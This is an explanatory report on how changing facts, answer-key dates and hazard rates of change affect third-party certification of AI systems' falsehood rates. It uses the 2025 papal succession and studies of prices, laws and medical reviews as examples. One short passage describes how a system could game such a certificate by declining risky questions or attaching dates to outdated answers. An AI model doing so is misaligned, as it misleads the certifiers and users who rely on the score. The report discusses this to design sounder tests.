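# Time-sensitive facts and changing ground truth in certifying the truthfulness of AI systems

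## What does a truthfulness certificate measure, and how can time upset it?

A truthfulness certificate would be a third party's statement that an AI system makes false claims at a rate below some threshold, say 5%. The rate would come from a test held on particular days. People would then rely on the certificate for months, while presidents leave office, prices move, parliaments amend laws and researchers overturn findings. An answer that was marked true in the test can be false when a user reads it, even if the system has not changed.

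In mid-April 2025, for example, a tester would have been right to mark "the current pope is Francis" as correct. Francis died on 21 April, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. On 28 May the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the pope was, and over the next two days the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Gemini and Copilot the same question. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports that all three assistants named Francis. Copilot gave the date of his death directly below its claim that he was the current pope.

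### From a sample of questions to a certificate

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) proposed such certificates, arguing that societies should hold AI systems to explicit standards of truthfulness and build institutions to check them. It distinguished certification, in which an evaluator examines a whole system before it goes into use, from adjudication, in which a body rules on a particular statement the system has already made. The difference matters when facts change, because a certifier vouches for statements the system has yet to make, so a certificate always contains a forecast.

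One measure Evans and colleagues discussed is how often falsehoods occur in a sample. A certifier would write a set of questions, collect the system's answers, pick out the factual claims and compare each with an answer key, a record of correct answers compiled on a particular date. The falsehood rate is the number of false claims divided by the number of claims checked. The result depends on what the certifier counts. Copilot's reply about the pope contained one false claim (Francis is pope) and one true one (he died on 21 April), so its falsehood rate is 50% if the certifier counts false claims and 100% if the certifier counts answers containing a false claim.

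A sample gives only an estimate, so the certifier has to allow for luck. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats certification as a statistical test of whether a model's true failure rate exceeds a user-chosen threshold. A cautious certifier presumes that the system fails too often and certifies it only if the sample would be very unlikely if that were true. Suppose the threshold is 5%, the sample has 1,000 independent claims, and the certifier accepts a 5% risk of passing a system whose true failure rate is exactly 5%. The system then passes with at most 38 false claims, or 3.8%. With a sample of 59 claims, it passes only if none are false.

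*Noisy but Valid* deals with the further trouble that the marker may itself be a language model, and an unreliable one. If the marker catches a share *t* of the false claims and wrongly flags a share *f* of the true ones, a true falsehood rate *R* shows up in the test as

*t* × *R* + *f* × (1 − *R*).

With *R* at 3%, *t* at 90% and *f* at 2%, the test would report about 4.6%. The paper's remedy is to estimate the marker's error rates on a small calibration set, then adjust the pass mark for those rates and the uncertainty in the estimates. But if the correction is worked out in March and *f* later rises because some recorded answers are no longer right, the correction won't remove the new error.

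*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how demanding certification can be. It studies small models that state how confident they are and hand over a question when their confidence falls below a cut-off. A statistical procedure certifies a cut-off if the error rate on the remaining answers provably stays under a limit. At a limit of 20%, the procedure certified Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B on ARC, a set of school science questions, and Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, the model kept only 43.6% of the questions and handed over the rest. No other pairing of model and question set was certified at 20%, and none was certified at 10%.

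The same experiments tested whether a cut-off chosen on ARC would carry over to TruthfulQA. Without recalibration of the models' stated confidence, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Both question sets were fixed, so the passing of time did not cause this. A certified rate is specific to the kind of question in the sample. If a certificate omits the mix of questions or the share that the system declined to answer, readers cannot tell what the rate covers.

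### Ground truth, answer key and the system's own sources

Ground truth is what is in fact the case, but a certifier works with an answer key that somebody compiled from reference works, official registers or expert judgement. *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a reply to Evans and colleagues on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, emphasises this gap: "we aim to require truthfulness; we actually require credibility", where credibility means passing the certifier's own process. The concern is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. A developer who wants the certificate will train for agreement with the process, which may or may not amount to training for truth.

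The passage of time can cause the same problem without anyone gaming the test. If the answer key still lists Francis as pope in June 2025, an assistant loses a mark for the true answer and gains one for the false answer. If the label were "credible" instead of "truthful", as the reply prefers, readers would at least know that the score depends on a process for establishing the facts. They still wouldn't know how old that process's information is, which is what they need to know for time-sensitive claims.

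An AI system can draw its answers from training data or from retrieved documents. A language model learns facts from its training data, which contains little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. For a given subject, the model's knowledge may reflect an earlier date, called the effective cutoff, than the published one. In retrieval, software fetches documents, for instance through a web search, and the model uses them in its answer. Retrieval can supply facts from after the cutoff, but only if the fetched documents are recent enough. A page from March 2025 that calls Francis the pope was accurate when written, but it is out of date for a question asked in late May about who is pope.

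### The dates behind an answer

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, distinguished three of the dates on which an answer depends. The model training date is the date of the latest document in the training data, the evidence date is when the retrieved documents were written, and the query date is when the user asks. They counted an answer as correct if it was correct on the query date, so the correct answer to "Where are the next Summer Olympics?", asked in 2006, is Beijing. They proposed lowering the system's confidence in a fact when the time between training and query is longer than the fact's expected lifetime. For example, the statement that the last Summer Games took place in Athens was true for four years, so a model queried five years after its training date should have less confidence in it.

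A certificate brings in two more dates, since somebody compiled the answer key on one day and somebody else reads the certificate on another. The query date also splits, because the certifier asks a question once, in the test, and users go on asking it. An invented timeline for a single question shows how far these dates can drift apart:

| Event | Date in the example | Pope on that date |
| --- | --- | --- |
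| Training data ends | 31 December 2024 | Francis |
| Author writes the page that the system retrieves | 2 March 2025 | Francis |
| Certifier compiles the answer key | 1 April 2025 | Francis |
| Certifier asks the question in the test | 10 April 2025 | Francis |
| User asks the same question | 29 May 2025 | Leo XIV |
| Buyer reads the certificate | 1 September 2025 | Leo XIV |

In this example, the model, the web page and the key were all correct on the day of the test, so the certifier was right to count "Francis" as true. But the buyer in September reads a falsehood rate in which that answer still counts as true. If the certifier had compiled the key in April and run the test in June, the score would have been wrong from the start.

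Evans and colleagues do not discuss this situation in the main text of *Truthful AI*, although parts of their scheme come close to it. They treat the evaluators' verdicts as open to re-evaluation. This works for correcting an error, when a claim turns out to have been false all along and a new verdict replaces the old one. When there is a new pope, however, the April verdict remains correct for April, and the claim needs a separate verdict for May.

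Evans and colleagues wanted AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", roughly, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Evaluators may use later information to decide whether a statement was false, but they judge negligence by the information available when the system made it. In late May 2025, about three weeks after Leo XIV was elected pope, an assistant with a working web search could have found the news. A model with no search and a 2024 cutoff could not, so if it named Francis as pope, its answer would be false but not obviously negligent. One could reply that such a model should know that popes die and should have added a date to its answer. A bare falsehood rate counts the answer "Francis" the same way for both systems, so the negligence standard offers no way to keep the rate current.

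### Why a certified rate stops holding

The most direct reason is that the world changes while the system's answers stay the same. Zhang and Choi scored question-answering systems built on answers from 2018 on one set of questions, first against the 2018 answers and then against answers that annotators had updated for 2021. A T5 language model, working from memory, matched 36.0% of the 2018 answers and 17.4% of the 2021 ones. DPR, a system that looked up passages in a fixed copy of Wikipedia, fell from 37.9% to 17.1%. Retrieval did not help because the copy was as old as the training data. All 322 questions had answers known to depend on time, and 157 of those answers had changed in three years, so a score on a certifier's mixed sample would surely fall less. The models were also weak by present standards, but the same changes would affect a strong model with the same fixed knowledge.

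A certificate has a smaller margin than that. Suppose the earlier system, tested on 1,000 claims with a pass mark of 38 false ones, made 30 false claims on the day of the test. If the facts behind nine of its correct claims then changed, its count would rise to 39 and the evidence would no longer support the certificate. If 25 changed, the count would rise to 55, a rate of 5.5%, even though the system's answers stayed the same.

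A retest can also mislead if the answer key is out of date. Suppose the certifier repeats the test after those 25 changes but uses the old key. The unchanged system gives its old answers, is again marked as making 30 false claims, and passes, though the true count is now 55. A rival system with good retrieval, equally accurate on everything else, gives the 25 new answers. It makes only 30 false claims, but it fails because the old key puts the count at 55. Using the old key therefore favours the outdated system on the facts that have changed, and a larger sample of the same kind would only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

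The third reason is that the developer changes the system by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or connecting it to another search service. Evans and colleagues addressed this by requiring that the deployed system be the one the evaluators certified. A certifier can enforce that by tying the certificate to a named version, so that a new version needs a new test or an argument for why the old result still applies. It is harder to say whether an assistant that searches the web has changed, because its answers can shift when other people edit their pages, even if the developer has done nothing. Still, the developer knows when the version changes and can report it.

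A developer's log does not record changes in the world, such as the death of a pope or the repeal of a tax. A certificate tied to exactly one frozen version of a system can still become unreliable, either because the facts changed or because the answer key was not updated. The rest of this report covers these two causes.

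## As of which date should an answer be judged true or false?

Suppose an assistant has training data up to March 2025 and no web search. In June 2025 a user asks it who the pope is, and it answers "Francis". Whether that counts as a false claim depends on the answer-date convention, the rule that fixes the date whose facts a marker uses. A certifier has four to choose from:

- Asking-date rule: use the facts on the day the user asks.
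- Cutoff rule: use the facts at the model's knowledge cutoff.
- Stated-date rule: use the facts on the date that the question or the answer names, and on the day of asking if neither names one.
- Key-date rule: use the facts on the day somebody compiled the answer key.

### The case for and against each rule

The asking-date rule fits what people normally mean. "Who is the pope?" is a question about now, and Zhang and Choi (2021) observed in *SituatedQA* that people often see no ambiguity in such questions because they take the present time and place for granted. The rule is hard to apply, though, because the certifier needs an answer key that is right on the day of the test, and two models tested in April and June face different facts. A frozen model's falsehood rate will also rise over time, as it should, because its users are getting more false answers. For a share price, even a date is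 not precise enough, and an assistant that spends an hour on research may finish after the price has changed.

The cutoff rule separates training failures from outdated knowledge, a distinction developers want when they compare training runs. If a model trained on data up to March 2025 cannot name the pope of that month, something went wrong in training, but if it cannot name the pope of June 2025, its training data may simply be too old.

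The rule works badly for a certificate, because the undated answer "Francis" misinforms a user in June but still counts as true. It would also judge models offered at the same time against different facts. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, which reproduces the standing instructions for the company's Claude models, puts the reliable cutoff of Sonnet 4.6 at the beginning of August 2025 and that of Opus 4.7 at the end of January 2026. If a minister resigned in October 2025, the two models could name different people as the current minister, and both answers would count as true. The rule also doesn't penalize a developer for letting a model become outdated.

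The cutoff date is also unclear. The software developer Simon Willison quotes instructions for a later model, Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic supplies news about export controls from after its training data ends. A marker would have to decide whether that news changes the model's cutoff, and for which subjects.

The stated-date rule works well when the date is in the question. "Who was pope on 1 March 2025?" has the same answer whenever somebody asks it, so the answer key needs only one entry for it. Few users include a date, so the rule needs a fallback. When the date comes from the answer instead, the system has chosen the date the marker will use to judge it, which creates a loophole.

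The key-date rule takes the least work, and any test with a fixed answer key in effect follows it. Every system is judged against the same answers, and anyone can repeat the test. But the date depends only on when the certifier compiled the key. A key compiled on 28 April 2025, after Francis's death and before the election of Leo XIV, would mark both names wrong as answers to who is pope. The later the certifier compiles the key, the closer this rule comes to the asking-date rule. OpenAI's question set SimpleQA avoids choosing a date by leaving out questions whose answers change, so its scores provide little evidence about time-sensitive claims.

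### One question under four rules

The table shows scores for four replies to "Who is the pope?", asked on 10 June 2025. The model's knowledge cutoff is in March, and the answer key is dated 1 April.

| Reply | Asking-date rule | Cutoff rule | Stated-date rule | Key-date rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Francis" | false | true | false | true |
| "As of March 2025, Francis" | false | true | true | true |
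| "Leo XIV" | true | false | true | false |
| "I cannot know" | no claim | no claim | no claim | no claim |
| Falsehood rate of the three claims | 67% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Under the asking-date rule, the marker compares the name with the pope on 10 June, so the dated reply fails even though it is a true statement about March. Under the cutoff rule, "Leo XIV" is false even though the user has the right name. A model without search could hardly have produced that name without guessing, but it can sometimes work out what happened after its cutoff. If a country elects a president in February and she takes office in April, a model trained on data up to March can correctly name her in June, but the cutoff rule would make that answer false.

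Three replies are too few to show the effect on a certified rate, so suppose the same model makes 1,000 claims. Of these, 960 concern facts that have not changed, and 20 of the 960 are false. The other 40 concern facts that changed after 1 April. The model gives the old answer without a date in 22 of them, adds "As of March 2025" to the old answer in 16, and gives the new answer in two.

Under the asking-date rule, 58 claims (5.8%) count as false, compared with 42 (4.2%) under the stated-date rule and 22 (2.2%) under either the cutoff rule or the April key. With the pass mark of 38 from the earlier example, the same answers earn the system its certificate under the cutoff rule or the April key, but not under the other two rules.

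### How SituatedQA fixes the date

Zhang and Choi built a set of questions in which the date is part of the task. They define the right answer as the one that would be correct if somebody asked the question on a given date. For instance, the right answer for the number of seasons of the television series *American Horror Story* is 9 on 13 September 2017 and 10 on 18 September 2019.

Annotators read questions from four existing English collections and identified those whose answers depend on when the question is asked. These made up at least 10% of every collection. Sorting the questions can be hard. An annotator who does not know Kazakhstan's history, for example, cannot tell whether its capital has ever changed.

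For each time-dependent question, a crowdworker with access to the English Wikipedia of February 2021 wrote a short timeline giving the current answer, the previous one, and the dates when each began and ended. A second worker checked the timelines in the development and test sets. The researchers then drew dates from the timelines, either the day an answer began to hold or up to two random dates while it held. They also assigned random dates to some questions whose answers do not change, so a system could not assume that a date always matters.

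They gave systems the date by adding a phrase to the question, as in "Who went number 1 in the WNBA draft as of 2017?" When they tested systems on undated questions, they treated the questions as being about the present, which for this data is February 2021. This amounts to the stated-date rule, with the day of asking as the fallback. The timelines would also suit a certifier, since one entry gives the answer for every date it covers. The wording of the date needs more care, because "the pope as of 2025" has two right answers.

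Adding the date to a question did little to help the systems of the time. One that looked up passages in Wikipedia answered 19.4% of questions correctly when given only the question, 18.6% with the date appended, and 23.0% after further training on dated questions. On questions whose answers do not change, appending a date cut its score from 44.2% to 28.8%. Those systems are weak by present standards, and a current model would surely handle "as of 2017" better.

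When the systems were given the bare question, 19.4% of the answers were right for the intended date, but 28.1% were right for at least one of the annotated dates. A marker who accepted any answer that had once been correct would therefore have raised the score by almost nine percentage points.

### Dated hedges and abstentions

Developers now ask for dated replies, like "As of March 2025, Francis". In April 2026 Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4.7 to answer as "a highly informed individual in January 2026" would when talking to somebody from the present. On questions such as who holds an elected office, the model was to give the latest information it had, acknowledge that this might be outdated and point the user to web search. It is unclear how widely such wording applies because, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the instructions for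 its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

Counting such a reply as false scores it the same as an undated "Francis", so the developer would gain nothing by training the model to give dated answers. Yet the user is much better off with the dated answer, which is true for the date it gives and includes a warning.

Counting it as true has the opposite problem. In the 1,000-claim example, the model could also date its other 22 old answers, and under the stated-date rule its count would drop from 42 to 20 although it knows no more than before. It could also pick an earlier date and give an answer that is true but useless, such as "As of 2012, Benedict XVI." An assistant with web search could add a date instead of searching. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) prevents this in its strict marking by accepting a reply that mentions the knowledge cutoff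 only if the fact has evidently not changed. For facts that have changed, this brings back the first problem.

It seems better to count the dated reply as neither. The marker would record a true claim about March and an unanswered question about June, leave the reply out of the falsehood rate for the present, and report the share of such replies alongside that rate. In the example, that gives 42 false claims out of 984, or 4.3%. The same rule has to apply to dated answers that are still right, or the system would get credit for those and no penalty for the outdated ones. A reply that is wrong for its own date, such as "As of March 2025, Benedict XVI", still counts as false. The certifier would also need to cap the share of dated replies, because a system that dated every answer would make no claims about the present to certify.

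"I cannot know" makes no claim about the papacy, so a falsehood rate leaves it out too. But it is also a claim about the system, true of a model without search and false of an assistant that could have looked up the answer. Anthropic's instructions for Opus 4.7 require the model to check that no suitable tool is available before telling a user that it has no access to something.

The simplest way for a system to game a falsehood rate is to decline every risky question, which leaves it few chances to be wrong. When Vu and colleagues tested models without web access in April 2023, GPT-4 refused to answer 60% of the questions about fast-changing facts and ChatGPT refused 16%. A rate computed only on the remaining answers would not show that difference, so a certifier should report the share of questions declined and set a maximum for it.

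### What does an undated sentence claim?

The sentence "Francis is pope" was true in early April 2025 and false in June. Philosophers of language disagree about whether the sentence made one claim that changed from true to false or a different claim on each date. The answer affects what a marker should record.

The logician Gottlob Frege argued in 1918 that the words of a present-tense sentence do not express a complete thought without the time of utterance. If someone says in summer that a tree is covered with green leaves and repeats the words in winter, the second utterance expresses a different thought, and the first thought remains true. On this view, a marker would need the date of every answer to know which claim to judge.

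In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) called a sentence "eternal" if its truth or falsity stays the same no matter who says it or when. "Francis is pope on 1 March 2025" comes close. A certifier could rewrite every answer in this form, mark it once and revisit it only to correct a mistake. But this method needs a separate convention for choosing which date to write in.

Later philosophers disagreed about whether propositions, the things that sentences express and people believe, can change their truth value. Eternalists hold that they cannot, so "Nixon is president" expresses a new proposition each time somebody says it. Temporalists hold that such a sentence typically expresses the same proposition every time, and that this proposition can go from true to false.

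David Kaplan's argument for temporalism starts from the observation that "Nixon was president" seems to mean "It was the case that: Nixon is president", which is true if the proposition after the colon was true at some earlier time. If that proposition already contained its own date, its truth would not change over time, and "Nixon was president" could never differ in truth from "Nixon is president". Richard (1982), in *Tense, Propositions, and Meanings*, replied that the past tense can instead operate on the sentence's meaning, the rule that determines which proposition the sentence expresses on each occasion of use. He noted that a temporalist who made this switch would get exactly the same logically valid formulas, so the logic of tense gives no reason to prefer Kaplan's version. Brogaard, who defends temporalism, agrees in *Time and Tense* (2017) that Kaplan's argument does not currently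 succeed.

Richard's argument for eternalism, as Brogaard presents it, bears more directly on a frozen model. Mary once believed that Nixon was president, and she still believes everything she once believed. It does not seem to follow that she believes Nixon is president today, but a temporalist must say that it does. Brogaard answers that most people accept the same reasoning when Obama replaces Nixon, so perhaps they reject the Nixon version only because its conclusion is absurd. She adds that memory seldom stores exact times, which is a difficulty for the view that every belief contains one.

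A model trained to March 2025 resembles Mary, whether or not it has beliefs. On the temporalist reading, it has stored "Francis is pope", which has since become false. On the eternalist reading, it has stored something about March that is still true, and it errs when it uses this to answer a question about June. The eternalist reading is probably the best defence of the cutoff rule, but "Francis" is still not a true answer in June, because the reply is in the present tense and the user can't tell that it describes March.

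Eternalists and temporalists agree that somebody who says "Francis is pope" in June 2025 says something false, but they would record it differently. An eternalist would give each dated answer one permanent verdict, while a temporalist would list a single claim with a verdict for each period, much like a SituatedQA timeline. The falsehood rate is the same either way once the certifier has chosen a convention.

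### Changed facts, corrected beliefs and retroactive rules

The election of Leo XIV changed a fact, but the April verdict on "Francis" still stands. An answer key may also be amended to correct an error. Suppose a statistics office announces that the economy grew by 0.3% in the first quarter and later revises the figure to a fall of 0.1%. The quarter had ended before either announcement, so, assuming the revision is right, an assistant that had reported growth of 0.3% was wrong from the start.

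The same goes for an overturned finding. In 1980 doctors generally blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, but later research showed that a bacterium causes a large share of them, as it already did in 1980.

Attributing a claim to its source helps when the claim is later corrected. "The office's first estimate was 0.3%" remains true after the estimate is revised. The user also loses little information from this wording, unlike from a dated hedge about the pope, because the first estimate was the best figure anyone had at the time. The marker then has to score the claim as a statement about an estimate.

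The choice of date also matters when a record or rule is changed retroactively. In 2012 the cyclist Lance Armstrong forfeited all the prizes he had won after 1 August 1998, including seven Tour de France titles, according to *Lance Armstrong doping case*. Somebody who said in 2010 that Armstrong held the 2003 title was right by the official record of 2010 but wrong by today's. Adding a date to the question does not help, since the claim already specified 2003. Similarly, if a parliament votes in November to raise a tax rate from 20% to 22% with effect from the previous January, an assistant that answered 20% in June stated the law then in force, but the taxpayer will still owe 22% on June's income.

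Theopolis Institute's *Nonfixity of past* (2008) summarises an exchange among philosophers of history about whether later events can alter the past. Arthur Danto pointed out that nobody could have written "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" in 1618, because the description depends on how long the war lasted. David Weberman argued further that the historical past itself is not fixed. A certifier can avoid this question by recording two dates for each entry, the date the claim is about and the date of the record that settles it. Database designers make the same distinction between valid time and transaction time. It also helps to separate the event from the status. Who finished the 2003 race in the shortest time is a different question from who holds the title, and the ruling affected only the title.

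### False, or only excusable?

A doctor who blamed ulcers on stress in 1980 was following the best evidence of the day. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, bases its rulings on when a statement was made and what information was available then, so it would probably rate her well. That standard is fair for judging a speaker, but a certificate is meant to tell users how often the answers are wrong. A patient whose ulcer was caused by bacteria got the wrong treatment, however reasonable the doctor was. Her answer was false when judged against ground truth, but it was also excusable, and a certifier can record both verdicts.

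A certifier can only use the evidence available on the day of the test, so on that day the two standards give the same score. The scores differ when the evidence later changes. A certifier who followed PolitiFact's principle would leave the old score as it was. That score would then measure agreement with the best evidence available at the time of the test, which is close to what the reply to *Truthful AI* called credibility.

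How the certifier treats an old score therefore depends on why an entry changed. Suppose a system made 30 false claims out of 1,000 in April. If ten officeholders named in its correct answers have left office by June, the April rate is still 3.0%, but the rate for the same answers in June is 4.0%. If researchers instead overturn ten findings that the system stated and the key had marked as true, the April rate should have been 4.0%. With 40 false claims against a pass mark of 38, the system should have failed in April, although the certifier could not have known that then.

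## How quickly do officeholders, prices, laws and scientific findings change?

In the last example, ten of 1,000 claims became outdated within two months, either because officeholders left or because researchers overturned findings. How realistic that is depends on the kind of fact. An American shop changes a typical price every few months, a large democracy keeps its leader for a few years, and most conclusions of medical reviews seem to last longer than that.

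### Hazard rate and half-life

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a fact that is still true will change. If it stays constant at λ per year, the share of facts still true after *t* years is

S(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*).

The half-life, the time after which half of the facts have changed, is ln(2)/λ, or about 0.693/λ. The average lifetime is 1/λ, which is longer because a few facts last a very long time. With a hazard rate λ of 0.10 per year, the half-life is 6.9 years, the average lifetime is ten years, and 9.5% of the facts change in the first year.

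A systematic review collects the trials on a medical question and combines their results. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and recorded when new evidence first signaled that a review needed updating. The median time to a signal was 5.5 years. Treating this median as a half-life gives a hazard rate of 0.693/5.5, or about 0.126 per year. If that rate is constant, 11.8% of reviews should have a signal within one year of publication and 22.3% within two, compared with the 15% and 23% that the study observed.

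The close match at two years is partly luck. For 7% of the reviews, a signal had already occurred by the day of publication, when the formula predicts none. This can happen because authors stop searching for trials well before a review comes out. Only 4% of reviews had a signal within one year of the end of the search, and 11% within two. A certifier who takes an answer from a review should therefore date it from the end of the search.

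### Officeholders and prices

The public record gives a rough rate of change for heads of government. From the start of 2000 to the end of 2024, the G7 countries changed their president (in the United States and France), chancellor (in Germany) or prime minister (in the others) 42 times. Over 175 country-years, that is a hazard rate of 0.24 per year and a half-life of 2.9 years. At this rate, about ten of 250 claims about different leaders would go out of date in two months.

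Individual countries differed widely from the average. Japan had 12 changes, Italy 11, the United Kingdom seven, the United States four, Canada and France three each, and Germany two. A country's past rate of change is also a poor guide to its next year. Britain kept the same prime minister from 1997 to 2007 but had three in 2022.

Chief executives last somewhat longer. *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?* (Kaplan and Minton, 2012) reports annual turnover of 15.8% at large American companies between 1992 and 2007, including departures caused by takeovers and bankruptcies. This corresponds to a half-life of four years.

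Prices change much faster. Bils and Klenow (2004), in *Some Evidence on the Importance of Sticky Prices*, studied American consumer price records from 1995 to 1997 for 350 categories of goods and services. In the median category, about 21% of prices changed each month, which implies an average of 4.3 months between changes and a half-life of three months.

Many price changes come from temporary sales. Nakamura and Steinsson (2008), in *Five Facts about Prices*, found that 19–20% of prices changed in a typical month including sales, but only 9–12% excluding them. When a sale ends, the price often returns to its old level and an outdated answer becomes true again, so the share of prices that have changed at least once overstates the share of old answers that are now false. A certifier could avoid some of these changes by asking for the regular price, which changes about half as often.

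Nakamura and Steinsson also found that price increases become more frequent when inflation rises. Both sets of figures come from years of low inflation, so they are probably too low for a high-inflation year like 2022.

### Laws

The available counts for laws mostly measure the size of the statute book, which is a poor guide to how often the answer to a legal question changes. In *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*, Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020) compared yearly snapshots of American and German federal statutes from 1994 to 2018. In each country, the text was more than 1.5 times as long in 2018 as in 1994. These figures measure net growth, so they don't change if a legislature replaces a 100-word rule with a different one of the same length. Katz and colleagues note that legislative activity is likely much higher than net growth suggests.

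They also matched provisions from one year to the next by their text and position, and could pair 94% to 100% of them. The unmatched share, up to 6% a year, is an unreliable estimate of the hazard rate. The matching deliberately tolerates small changes in wording, so if a parliament replaces "20%" with "22%" in a long tax provision, the two versions would probably still match, even though the answer to "What is the tax rate?" has changed. An unmatched provision may also be an old rule that somebody has thoroughly redrafted.

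A legal answer can also change when the provision it cites stays the same. If one section takes its definition of "employee" from another, amending that definition changes what the first section requires, and a certifier who checks only the cited section would miss the change. *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021) found that German statutes contained about 70% more cross-references in 2019 than in 1998.

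*NitiBench+* (2026) compared old Thai court decisions with current law. Only the Supreme Court's decisions from the 2020s were more than 80% aligned with the current text of the statutes. The courts' decisions also went out of date for different reasons. The Supreme Court relies on codes that parliament has amended gradually over decades, while a specialised appeal court relies on commercial, labour and family codes amended over the past decade.

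*Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) traced published answers to legal questions back to the laws they cite and found that a third of the answers now cite at least one law that is no longer in force. Some of those laws lost force after the answer was published. Other answers cited only laws that had already lost force, which is the writer's mistake and not evidence of how quickly law changes. The share of false answers could also be well below a third, because the new law may contain the same rule as the old one.

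Better estimates of how quickly laws change would require question sets that record which version of a statute each answer relies on. *NitiBench+* examined 53 legal question sets and found that only nine recorded this.

### Scientific findings

In the 2007 study of systematic reviews, a "signal" that a review needed updating could be a change in statistical significance, a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect, new information about harm, or a caveat that would affect a doctor's decision. A review can have one of these signals while its main conclusion still stands.

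Changes in conclusions are rarer. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results of Cochrane Pregnancy* cites earlier studies in which 3% to 9% of updates to Cochrane reviews changed the results and conclusions. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, had a policy of updating them every two years. If the updates had kept to that schedule, the hazard rate for conclusions would be 0.015 to 0.047 per year, at most about a third of the rate for signals.

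In practice the gaps are longer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, found a median of 57.2 months between updates among reviews updated at least once. With gaps that long, the same 3% to 9% would mean a hazard rate of only 0.006 to 0.020. But 64.3% of the 8,477 reviews had never been updated, and we can't infer much from these, because the evidence may have stayed the same or nobody may have had time to check.

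Clinical guidelines turn findings into instructions for doctors. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) traced 619 recommendations from 11 American cardiology guidelines into the next version of each. All were in the strongest class, meaning that doctors should carry out the procedure or treatment. The new versions kept 80.0% of them, weakened or reversed 9.2%, and left out 10.8%. The omissions are hard to score because a committee may drop a recommendation after finding it wrong or because it has become too obvious to include.

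The new versions kept 90.5% of recommendations based on several randomised trials but only 73.7% of those based on opinion, so a certifier could sort medical claims by the strength of their evidence before any of them change. The medical field may matter too. In the 2007 study, reviews on cardiovascular topics reached a signal at 2.7 times the rate of other reviews.

Britain's health guidance body, NICE, has tracked how long its own advice lasts. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, studied 1,182 recommendations that NICE revised as new evidence arrived. NICE updated or withdrew half of the drug recommendations within 335 days. An earlier analysis that they cite found that ordinary NICE guidelines had a median lifespan of 60 months. The figures are not quite comparable, since a whole guideline may need revising when only a few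 of its recommendations do.

The table converts these figures as if every hazard rate were constant. It omits laws because none of the counts above gives a usable rate.

| Fact | Figure | Hazard rate per year | Half-life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American shop price, including sales | 19–20% change per month | 2.5–2.7 | about 3 months |
| American shop price, excluding sales | 9–12% change per month | 1.1–1.5 | 5–7 months |
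| NICE drug recommendation on COVID-19 | median of 335 days | 0.76 | 11 months |
| Head of government or president in the G7 | 42 changes in 175 country-years | 0.24 | 2.9 years |
| Chief executive of a large American company | 15.8% change per year | 0.17 | 4.0 years |
| Ordinary NICE guideline | median of 60 months | 0.14 | 5 years |
| Systematic review, until a signal for updating | median of 5.5 years | 0.13 | 5.5 years |
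| Conclusion of a Cochrane review | 3–9% change per update, assuming two-year gaps | 0.015–0.047 | 15–46 years |

The hazard rate means something slightly different in the medical rows. An overturned medical claim was false all along, as with stomach ulcers, so the rate describes how often experts find such errors or otherwise revise their advice. A poorly studied field could have a low rate because nobody is looking for errors.

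### Can edit histories supply the rates?

Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, stores facts such as a footballer's team or a politician's office and records every edit. Most edits don't reflect changes in the world, so edit counts give a poor estimate of hazard rates, even though they would be easy to collect for thousands of kinds of fact.

In *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022) examined the entries of 2,533 Premier League footballers, which had 4,429 changes in 2020. They sampled 50 changes to each of four properties and determined the reason for each change by hand. About 9% reflected something new in the world, such as a transfer, while 62% were late additions of older facts and 29% were corrections. Real changes made up 17% of the sampled edits to a player's team and none of those to the country he represents. Treating every edit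 in this sample as a real change would overestimate the hazard rate about elevenfold.

They also trained simple statistical models to tell which facts had changed between 2017 and 2020, using samples in which half of the facts had changed. The best models used the words in a person's current Wikipedia article. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.5, they reached 0.83 for footballers' teams, 0.73 for politicians' positions and 0.64 for the head coaches of football clubs.

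These scores are weak evidence about forecasting, because an article written after a transfer may just report it. Age is a fairer test, since anyone can know it in advance. Age scored 0.75 for footballers' teams but only 0.53 for politicians' positions.

### RecencyQA: sorting questions by rate of change

A certifier with thousands of questions can't run a separate study for each kind of fact. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) tried using language models to estimate how often answers change. Their question set, RecencyQA, sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer should change, from "within an hour" to "never". The answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" changes every few years, while the chemical symbol for gold stays the same.

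The researchers labeled each question by asking the language model Llama 3.3 to classify it 13 times and taking the most common reply. Using twelve classes guarantees only that some class appears at least twice, although the researchers reasoned that 13 replies would always produce a majority. More seriously, the labels are a model's guesses, and nobody compared them with how often the answers had actually changed.

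The researchers also marked 1,121 questions as having a rate of change that depends on context. Their example is "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?", where the answer can change within hours during the Games and then stays fixed until the next ones. Any single hazard rate describes such questions poorly, but the labels are a rough guide to which questions these are. Three other models voted on whether each rate depended on context. The researchers overruled a "no" vote if Llama had given more than one class, and discarded the question if the vote was "yes" but Llama had always given the same class. The final label therefore depends on whether Llama's replies varied, which could happen because the rate really depends on context or because Llama was uncertain.

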